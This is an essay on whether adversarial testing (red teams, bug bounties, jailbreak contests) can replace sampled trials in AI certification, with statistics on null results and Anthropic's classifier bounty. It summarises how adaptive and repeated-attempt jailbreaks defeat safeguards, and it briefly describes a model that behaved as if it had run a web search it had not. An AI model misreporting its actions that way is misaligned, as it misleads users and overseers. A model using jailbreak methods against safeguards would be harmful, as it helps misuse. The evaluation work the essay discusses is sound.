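# Red-teaming, bug bounties and jailbreak challenges as evidence in AI certification

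## Certificates, sampled trials and the three kinds of adversarial testing

A certificate for an AI system is an assessor's formal statement that a named system meets a stated claim, within a stated scope and period. Two kinds of test can supply the evidence. In a sampled trial, testers run the system on cases drawn from a defined population and estimate how often it fails. In adversarial testing, people or programs search for inputs that make it fail. AI developers already do a good deal of adversarial testing through their own attack teams (internal red teams), rewards for outsiders who report flaws (bug bounties) and public contests (jailbreak challenges). It is an open question whether such continuous attack could replace sampled trials as the basis of a certificate. The answer depends largely on what an assessor can learn from an attack that fails.

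### What a certificate contains

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards but does not certify anything. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Because the assurance must come from an independent body, a developer that publishes its own test results has not obtained a certificate, however good the results are.

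Ordinary computer security has a well-developed template for certificates. Under the EUCC scheme, which the European Union (2025) sets out in a regulation, accredited bodies certify hardware and software against a family of security standards called the Common Criteria. Each certificate must name the product and its version, the holder, the body that issued the certificate, the laboratory that ran the tests and the responsible national authority. It states the claim as an assurance level and a level of vulnerability assessment, and gives an issue date and a period of validity, normally five years at most. Most of the evidence is in a certification report that the issuing body publishes with the certificate. The report records the product's exact settings during the tests and lists the assumptions behind the result, such as how a buyer must install and configure the product. Holders also promise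 that whatever they sell under the certificate is "strictly identical" to the certified product.

A hypothetical chatbot certificate might cover version 4.1 of the model, with its filters on and reached through the company's own website. The certified claim is that the model gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. A named independent laboratory tested 3,000 conversations in March, and the certificate lapses after a year. These details cover the six things a reader needs: the claim, the system version, the conditions of use, the evidence, the assessor and the period of validity. Without the version number, nobody could tell whether the certificate still applied after an update.

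The EU's AI Act provides for certificates of this sort for some high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, as of April 2026, requires the certificate to give the provider's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions on its validity and the data identifying the system. The assessor, which the Act calls a notified body, can require further tests and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. The same assessor must also assess any change to the system that could affect compliance. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits validity to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and requires the assessor to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct it in time. Neither text sets a sample size or a pass rate, so technical standards or the assessor's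 judgement must determine the amount of testing.

### The sampled trial and the rule of three

The medical-advice claim in the invented certificate concerns a rate, so a sampled trial is the natural way to test it. Testers first have to define the population they are sampling. For software, the US National Academies define it as all possible scenarios of use, each represented at its true frequency, and want the description to cover infrequent and exceptional scenarios as well as typical ones. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system receives in real use its operational profile. A shop's chatbot might be asked about deliveries in half of its conversations, refunds in a third, and a medicine in one of every hundred. Testers who want to know how the chatbot will do in practice draw their cases in those proportions, or pull conversations at random from recent logs.

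A sample often contains no failures. As Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, the standard formula for a margin of error then breaks down. It gives a margin of zero, as if the system could never fail. The usual substitute is the rule of three.

Let p be the true share of conversations in which the system fails, and suppose testers draw n conversations independently. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

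(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The exact calculation gives 0.0998%, so the approximation's error is negligible at this size. With only ten trials the approximation is noticeably rough, giving 30% instead of the exact 26%.

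"95% confidence" means that testers who use this method repeatedly will set the bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace the rule to a standard exact method, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. They also show that a Bayesian analysis gives the same answer if it starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. They warn against the common mistake of reading three as the maximum number of failures in future trials. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the next 3,000 conversations would contain three failures on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

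Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect never appears in a trial, drug-safety staff set the upper limit on its risk at three divided by the number of patients, and they can do the same for subgroups of age or sex. If one chatbot conversation in a hundred concerns a medicine, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 such conversations. Even if all 30 are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate for that subject is still about 10%.

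Low failure rates also take many trials to demonstrate. A bound of one in a million requires three million conversations without a failure, and a single failure among 3,000 raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent and follow the operational profile, that the system stays the same throughout, and that graders recognise failures. Three thousand rewordings of one question are much less informative than 3,000 separate conversations.

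### Sampling rules in force: China

China already uses sampling to assess AI services that are open to the public. The current national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025; Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert state power, ethnic discrimination and disclosure of trade secrets. An appendix of reference methods gives the sample sizes.

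| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum random draw | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety of outputs, people grading | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Safety of outputs, software grading | same bank | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

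The last row stops a provider from passing by having its model refuse everything. Providers must update each bank at least once a month and have a way to reassess the service after an important model update. The appendix applies the same approach to training data. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

These are sampled trials, but the samples come from a question bank rather than an operational profile. The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks (those under "socialist core values" and discrimination) and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These quotas don't reflect how often users raise each subject. A chatbot that scores 90% probably goes wrong in far fewer than one in ten ordinary conversations, since most people ask about other things.

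The pass mark is also loose by the standards of the rule of three, under which 1,000 clean answers would put the failure rate on the bank below 0.3%. The Chinese rule allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. It also makes no allowance for chance in which questions are drawn, so a model that handles exactly 90% of the bank acceptably would pass either of the first two tests only about half the time.

Passing is not certification in ISO's sense either. The 2024 document that preceded the standard, archived as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, addresses providers that assess their own services as part of filing with the authorities. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing process, according to the Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). The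 cybersecurity bureau of China's police ministry describes filing as an entry procedure and says that it is not proof of safety, according to a December 2026 report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*.

### Jailbreaks and the people who look for them

Unlike a random sample from a question bank or the logs, adversarial testing imitates a user who keeps rephrasing a harmful request until the model complies. It usually tests a safeguard, meaning any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers can train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, or ban the accounts of people who misuse it.

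A jailbreak is a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards. Some work only for one question or in one context. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons, which makes it far more useful to someone with a long project and many questions. So that testers can score universality, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, an announcement apparently from 2024, counts a jailbreak as universal if it gets the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions. Each study picks its own number. If one campaign requires answers to five out of ten questions and another requires all ten, "no universal jailbreak found" is a stronger result in the first, because the attackers failed to meet an easier target.

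An internal red team is a group of testers whom the developer employs or hires to attack its own system. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reviews an early published case from 2022, in which Ethan Perez and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had a language model write test questions for the company's own chatbot. Internal teams can test a system long before release and can use a model to ask far more questions than a person could type. The developer also controls what outsiders learn about the results.

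A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes one that runs through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with independent security researchers. As of March 2026, applicants went through a selection process and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Those accepted received a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its live filters. Anthropic paid up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers were, and kept sole discretion over what qualified. Participants could say publicly that the program existed and that they belonged to it, but they needed permission to reveal anything else, including flaws the company had already fixed. Anthropic could store and publish everything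 they submitted but did not have to.

A jailbreak challenge is a public contest, usually with prizes, to defeat a model's safeguards. In September 2025, HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day challenge with 504 registrants and 11 tasks. The platform recorded the time, player and team for every task launch and every solved task. Bozdemir and colleagues used the launches as a rough measure of effort and published aggregate figures. The contestants attacked scenarios built for the event, so the logs are better evidence about the contestants than about any product an assessor might certify.

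| | Internal red team | Bug bounty | Jailbreak challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who attacks | The developer's staff or contractors | Outsiders, often after vetting | Members of the public who enter |
| Access | Potentially anything, including unreleased versions and internal documents | The live system or a copy, sometimes a safeguard before release | Whatever system the organisers set up |
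| Pay | Salary or fee, whatever the outcome | A reward for each accepted report | Prizes or rewards for judged entries |
| Record | Whatever the developer decides to log | Submitted reports, plus attempts if the company logs them | Successful entries, sometimes attempts as well |
| Who sees the results | The developer, and anyone it chooses to tell | Mainly the company | Organisers and judges, and often the public in summary |

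These are typical arrangements, and real campaigns mix them. For example, Anthropic's earlier program invited bounty hunters to attack a safeguard before release, which gave outsiders some of the early access that an internal team has. Bozdemir and colleagues consider the three methods complementary. They say that bounties reveal flaws in deployed systems, contests show how skill is distributed among attackers and how tactics spread, and red teams can systematically test different models and configurations.

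Adversarial testing can also involve sampling. At DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas, one public challenge asked entrants to attack the claims in a model card, the document in which a developer states what its model can do and where it falls short. One claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. According to a participant from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, entrants had to show a panel of judges that the model misbehaved more often than the card stated, so a single bad answer was not enough. In effect, they had to run sampled trials on populations they chose themselves, and the higher tier of rewards required hundreds of samples.

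## The argument for replacing sampled trials with adversarial testing

A trial of 3,000 ordinary conversations can show that a chatbot rarely gives dangerous medical advice. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot will refuse to help with a biological weapon, because people who want that kind of help do not behave like ordinary users. The argument for replacing trials with adversarial testing starts from this difference:

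1. A sampled trial supports conclusions only about the population that testers sampled.
2. Malicious users choose their inputs.
3. Anyone who finds a failure can repeat it and share it.
4. Adversarial testers search for failures as malicious users do.
5. Therefore, adversarial testing should replace the sampled trial.

The premises about sampling, choice and sharing hold up well, with some qualifications. The remaining premise, that testers search as malicious users do, is harder to show. The conclusion is too broad, because all four premises concern misuse and a certificate may also have to cover accidents and needless refusals.

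### Rare inputs and the limits of a sample

The premise about sampling is basic statistics. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless testers have some reason to link the two. In the worst case, the harmful inputs are all of a kind that users submit constantly but testers hardly tried.

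Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real queries. A test on either set that finds no failures is therefore poor evidence about ordinary use.

Even a sample that matches ordinary use will miss very rare inputs. Suppose one input always makes a chatbot give weapons instructions, and it turns up once in 100 million random draws from the operational profile. A trial of a million conversations has about a 1% chance of including it. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 million conversations without a failure to bring their 95% upper bound on the failure rate down to the true rate.

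A clean trial would describe ordinary use correctly. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the failure happens about once a day. But someone who has found the input gets the instructions every time. If that person posts it online and 1,000 people each use it ten times a day, there are 10,000 failures a day. The failure rate has then gone from one in 100 million to about one in 10,000 because the operational profile has changed, even though the model is the same.

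The largest published trials are far too small. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They warn that simulating a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

### Choosing inputs, repeating them and passing them on

Malicious users choose their inputs, almost by definition. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make the same distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* when they separate misuse from mistakes. They think standard engineering practice, including testing, can greatly reduce mistakes because no adversary is involved.

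Malicious users also choose how often to ask. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none counted as a success. When they sent each request 100 times, identically worded, a second language model acting as judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or off-topic, so 50% may overstate the danger, but one refusal was clearly weak evidence that the model would refuse again.

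The arithmetic is simple if attempts are independent. With a chance p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

At p = 1%, 90 attempts give a 60% chance.

The premise about repeating and sharing assumes that the failure is real, and automated judges often misjudge whether it is. In the same study, one type of attack had a success rate of 96.0% when measured by a check for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when measured by the model judge. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one target model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

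A real failure is useful to others only until the developer blocks it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, measures how effective known attacks still are. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced the consortium's method, which compares a model's answers to plain harmful requests with its answers to the same requests after testers apply a published jailbreak. The drop in the share of safe answers is called the "resilience gap".

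The current version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 264 requests in 11 categories of harm and counted results from 11 attacks. Under attack, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average increase of 7.57 percentage points. For the three smallest models the average increase was about 21 points, though three models are too few to generalize about size. Published attacks evidently still work against some systems. Open-weight models are an especially hard case because a developer cannot force people to replace the copies they have downloaded.

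### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

The MLCommons benchmark runs the same adversarial attacks on every model, and nobody revises a failed attack to find one that works. This makes scores comparable across models, but a good score shows resistance only to those attacks, and a malicious user can try others.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much difference adaptation makes. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

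| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search that adapts to the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The rows are not quite comparable. Franco tried six templates on every request and calculated the success rate per attempt, whereas the rate for adaptive search is per request, however many prompts the search used. But this explains only part of the difference. Even if every template success against Opus 4.8 involved a different request, templates would have worked on about 1% of requests, roughly an eighth of the rate for adaptive search. An assessor who had used only the templates would have thought both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost unbreakable.

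The adaptive attacks also took little effort. Another language model ran them without a human expert, and they usually succeeded within one or two rounds of revision. Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor under both types of attack it faced, but Franco tested it with a newer attacking model, which may explain some of the difference.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that defences with low reported failure rates failed against attackers who adapted to them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes adaptive attack a rule of experimental design, and tests defences against an adversary that knows which defence it faces.

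Adversarial testing can replace sampled trials only if it is adaptive. It is still hard to establish whether adaptive testers search for failures the way malicious users do. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so outsiders cannot compare the two directly. Some differences are visible, however. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with researchers, most studies still use simplified single prompts. The interviewees thought that effective red teaming should also cover longer conversations. The MLCommons benchmark is also limited to single prompts.

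Testers and malicious users also differ in effort. Shah and colleagues describe a "naive" argument that if a developer's own testers cannot cause harm with a model, outsiders cannot either. They add that a bad actor may try much harder than the testers did. They propose giving the red team advantages that outsiders lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the model with looser settings. This seems sensible, but it deliberately departs from imitating malicious users. A more accurate premise would be that good adversarial testers search at least as effectively as the malicious users the certificate covers. An assessor would need evidence of that for each campaign.

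### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

If testers could use a modest sample to predict failures it did not contain, there would be less reason to replace sampled trials. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, mostly with Anthropic models. Their method relies on the fact that a model may refuse a query almost every time and still have a small chance of answering it. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Testers can measure it for each query and see how fast the highest values rise as the number of queries grows.

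Let p be the elicitation probability of the worst query in a set of n. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They then extend the line to a larger n, assuming that ln p moves closer to zero by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. ln p has gone from −9.2 to −6.9, which is a quarter closer to zero. Two more reductions of a quarter bring it to −3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should succeed about 2% of the time.

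For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

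These results are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a certificate. The main test also used the probability of one harmful output as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the researchers correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The limits of the study matter more for the replacement argument. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt and that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and they extrapolated across no more than three orders of magnitude. Forecasting might work for the one-in-100-million input if similar inputs sometimes came close to succeeding, but if it is an odd string unlike anything else users type, there may be no near misses to extrapolate from.

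Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied repeated attempts at the same requests. They ran three automated attacks on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts at each request, they predicted the share of requests on which the attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. If A(n) is the share after n attempts, their formula is

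A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from how much success rates vary across requests. For instance, if A(100) = 60% and α = 0.3, the formula predicts a success rate of about 80% after 1,000 attempts.

The predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which extrapolates from each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points, partly because it assumes that if 100 attempts at a request all fail, no later attempt will succeed. One attack also did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can mislead an assessor.

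The formula is impressively accurate, but it assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker keeps using the same method. An assessor can use it to predict what happens if someone runs a known attack ten times longer, but not what happens if someone invents a better one.

Several newer methods estimate failure rates too low for ordinary sampling to measure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many partial answers and devote more computing to those that seem likelier to end in the failure being measured. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to estimate harmful outputs with a probability of around one in 10,000. If a twentyfold saving carried over to the one-in-100-million input, the trial would shrink from 300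 million conversations to 15 million, which is still very large.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. However, they used tiny models of one to four layers, and the event was the model choosing a particular next word or word fragment. Their method and the one from Liu and colleagues both use a model's internal activity, which an outside assessor may not be able to see.

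These methods make sampling more efficient, and some may eventually make very rare accidents measurable. But they still require a specified distribution, and a malicious user can always go outside it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) contrasts red teaming, which looks for inputs that cause severe failures, with its own method, which estimates how probable such behaviour is under a stated distribution of prompts.

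### What sampled trials still measure

Some failures occur without an attacker. In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They found in retrospect that this procedure would have exposed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. No one had provoked this behavior, and a red team looking for weapons instructions would have had little reason to look for it.

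The same study compared two ways of predicting behaviour after release, trials in a simulated deployment and deliberately difficult prompts. The difficult prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulated deployment predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Prompts chosen because they cause misbehaviour therefore seem to be a poor guide to how often it occurs.

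The simulation also made serious errors. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2. It did no better than simply assuming that every rate would match the previous model's, mainly because many rates barely changed. Even so, OpenAI could compare its forecasts with measured rates after release. An adversarial campaign that finds ten jailbreaks produces no comparable forecast. As Jones and colleagues note, a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

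Adversarial tests also don't detect needless refusals. Maple and colleagues observe that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". Three of the larger models in their benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers to adversarially altered prompts than to plain requests. This could be real robustness, but the models may also have failed to understand the altered prompts, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak.

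Franco's results raise a similar problem. The adaptive search succeeded much less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 also replied to only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that the models answered, the search succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Declining to reply is a good defence against a harmful request, but testers need a sample of legitimate requests, like the one in China's standard, to find out whether the model declines those too.

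### Three versions of the proposal

Under full replacement, an assessor would run no sampled trials and so could not issue the hypothetical medical-advice certificate, because its claim is about a rate. A competent red team could probably get a dangerous answer from a chatbot that fails once in 100 conversations and from one that fails once in a million. The two systems would look equally bad, though one is 10,000 times safer in ordinary use. Full replacement is the numbered argument's conclusion, and it should be rejected.

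A narrower version of the argument is that adversarial testing should replace sampled trials only for claims about misuse. This is quite convincing for severe harms. If a single detailed answer could help someone build a biological weapon, the failure rate across cooking and homework questions is almost irrelevant. The argument is less convincing for scam messages or spam, where the damage depends on volume and an assessor would still want to know how often the system helps. Even for severe misuse, the assessor would still need a trial on legitimate requests, including ones from biology students and doctors. The certificate would also have to describe the attackers it covers, since testers may have tried less hard than a determined criminal would.

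The third version combines the methods and has the best support. Sampled trials would cover accidents, wrongful refusals and the frequency of harm, and adaptive attacks would cover deliberate misuse. Each method can improve the other. When a red team finds a jailbreak, the developer can search recent conversations to see how many people already use it. The red team can also try to worsen any unfamiliar failure found in a trial. Sampling can help testers decide how to spend their budget, too. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts. They chose correctly 63% of the time overall, and 79% of the time when one option was more than 100 times as likely to succeed as the other.

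Using both methods costs more than using one, and it gives the assessor two kinds of result that cannot be combined into a single score. A low accident rate does not make up for an easy route to weapons instructions. According to Shah and colleagues, red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but more research is needed to connect that difficulty to overall risk. Until that connection is made, a certificate should state the two results as separate claims.

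## What it shows when no attacker succeeds

Many red-team campaigns and public contests end without a successful attack. Such a null result can mean that the system has no flaw of the kind the testers were looking for, or that it has one and they missed it. Before relying on a null result, an assessor needs some idea of how likely the testers were to miss such a flaw.

### Detection power and Bayes' rule

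A campaign's detection power is the probability that it would find a flaw of a given kind if the flaw were there. Call it d. Let π be the probability, judged before the campaign, that the system has a flaw that attackers covered by the certificate could find. If the judges never accept a false report, a null result can come about in two ways. Either the flaw exists and the testers miss it, with probability π(1 − d), or there is no flaw, with probability 1 − π. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the flaw exists despite the null result:

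P(flaw | null result) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that the system can be broken. A null result from a campaign with 60% power lowers that to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. With 10% power, it falls only to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%, so the assessor has learned almost nothing. A press release could describe both campaigns in the same words. Lowering the probability to just under 5% would require about 95% power.

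The starting probability matters as well. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that a system can be broken is still 78% sure after a null result from the campaign with 60% power. A high starting point is reasonable for AI safeguards, because Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke defences that had also looked strong in their developers' tests.

Repeating the campaign helps if the new testers try different attacks. Two independent null results at 60% power lower the assessor's probability from 50% to about 14%. But if both teams try the same attacks, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed, and the probability will stay close to 29%.

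Assessors rarely know d, the chance that an exercise finds a flaw if one exists. An assessor who thinks d is equally likely to be 60% or 10% should average the chances of a miss, 40% and 90%, to get 65%. If the assessor started with a 50% chance that the system had a flaw, a null result lowers it to 39%.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demo

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that check what a user asks and what the model answers. The company trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty on a prototype. Of the 405 people invited, an estimated 183 took an active part. They had to find a single jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted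 if it had at least half the relevant detail of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. The 3,000 figure is conservative, since the researchers' mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

Some participants partly succeeded. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard, but none answered more than five in as much detail as an unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned to exploit the automatic grader with long or loosely related answers.

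One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let participants receive a little more text after the filter had flagged an answer. They didn't count the report because the classifier had worked. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but a certificate normally covers the whole product, and a customer could have exploited the same error. Under such a certificate, the campaign might not have ended in a null result.

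In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a classifier-protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one of eight questions, and that they held more than 300,000 chats with the model and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

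| | Bounty | Public demo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Probably an updated version that added 0.38 percentage points to refusals |
| Questions | Ten, on four types of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339 who passed at least one question, open entry |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
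| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Feedback | For most of the program, one retry after grading | Automatic grader that participants could use repeatedly |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The safeguards had changed considerably since the prototype, which refused so much that Anthropic could not have sold it. The company then gave the classifiers many more examples of harmless content, reset their thresholds and built them from a smaller model. Anthropic did not explicitly say that the demo ran this updated version, but the updated classifiers in the study also covered chemical weapons. The prototype blocked nearly half of all traffic, and a filter that strict will stop many jailbreaks for that reason alone, so the new version may have been easier to break.

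The test had changed too. Anthropic points out that participants learned immediately from the demo's grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a live product it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Both conditions helped the attackers and so made the demo more likely to reveal weaknesses.

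In an automated test before the demo, 4.4% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against the updated classifiers, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. None of the prompt alterations Sharma and colleagues tried got answers to all ten questions in that test, and they took this as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. In the demo, which may have used the same classifiers, human attackers found a universal jailbreak within a week.

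### What 3,000 hours could rule out

The two results could also be compatible even if neither the safeguards nor the test changed. Suppose every hour of attack has the same small, independent chance of producing a universal jailbreak. The rule of three then applies to hours as it does to conversations. With no success in 3,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/3,000, or one success per 1,000 hours.

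The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. Even before the demo, the bound calculated from the bounty allowed for three or four in that time. At the demo's rate, a 3,000-hour campaign would find none about 44% of the time, so the demo did not contradict the bounty.

This reasoning treats an hour from one person as equal to an hour from anyone else, and the demo gives several reasons to doubt that. In total, the demo had 13,960 users, who spent more than 10,000 hours attacking it. Over 6,000 of those hours came from people who did not get past a single question. Including them would have lowered the success rate from one per 3,700 hours to about one per 10,000, though the system was the same. Anthropic sensibly left them out, but an assessor should be wary of a null result whose hours include many beginners.

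All four successful participants finished on the last two days of seven. If hours were interchangeable and people had worked equally hard every day, the chance of that would be (2/7)^4, which is below 1%. Effort probably wasn't even, since Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. But attackers also learn as they go, so they are more likely to succeed in their fortieth hour than in their first.

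Because testers learn as they work, it matters how a campaign's hours are divided among them. Suppose a jailbreak takes any skilled tester 40 hours to develop. A campaign of 300 people working ten hours each will miss it, while 30 people working 100 hours each will probably find it, yet both campaigns can report 3,000 hours. In Anthropic's bounty, active participants averaged about 16 hours each, or 26 on the higher estimate of total effort. People who later tested a similar design reported needing 27 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, so the average bounty participant may have stopped too soon.

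### Lessons from locks, ciphers and electronic voting

In 1998, companies were offering prizes to anyone who could break their encryption and advertising the lack of a winner as proof of security. In an essay that year, "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests", the cryptographer Bruce Schneier asked whether ten people who work 100 hours each have done 1,000 hours of analysis, since they may all have tried the same dozen attacks. They may also lack the necessary skill. He concluded that a product that survives a contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that never entered.

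The Bramah lock is a much older example. From about 1790, locksmith Joseph Bramah's London firm displayed a lock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Nobody picked the lock for about 60 years. Alfred Hobbs, an American locksmith in London for the Great Exhibition, opened it in 1851 after about 51 hours of work spread over 16 days.

The detection power of a standing offer depends on how many skilled people made a serious attempt, and the sixty years this one stood don't show how many did. Hobbs had proper access to the lock and time to work with tools he had built for it, so his attempt was a far more powerful test than an average year of the offer. Before he started, the firm could fairly have said that nobody had claimed the prize, but it could not have inferred that an expert would need more than 51 hours.

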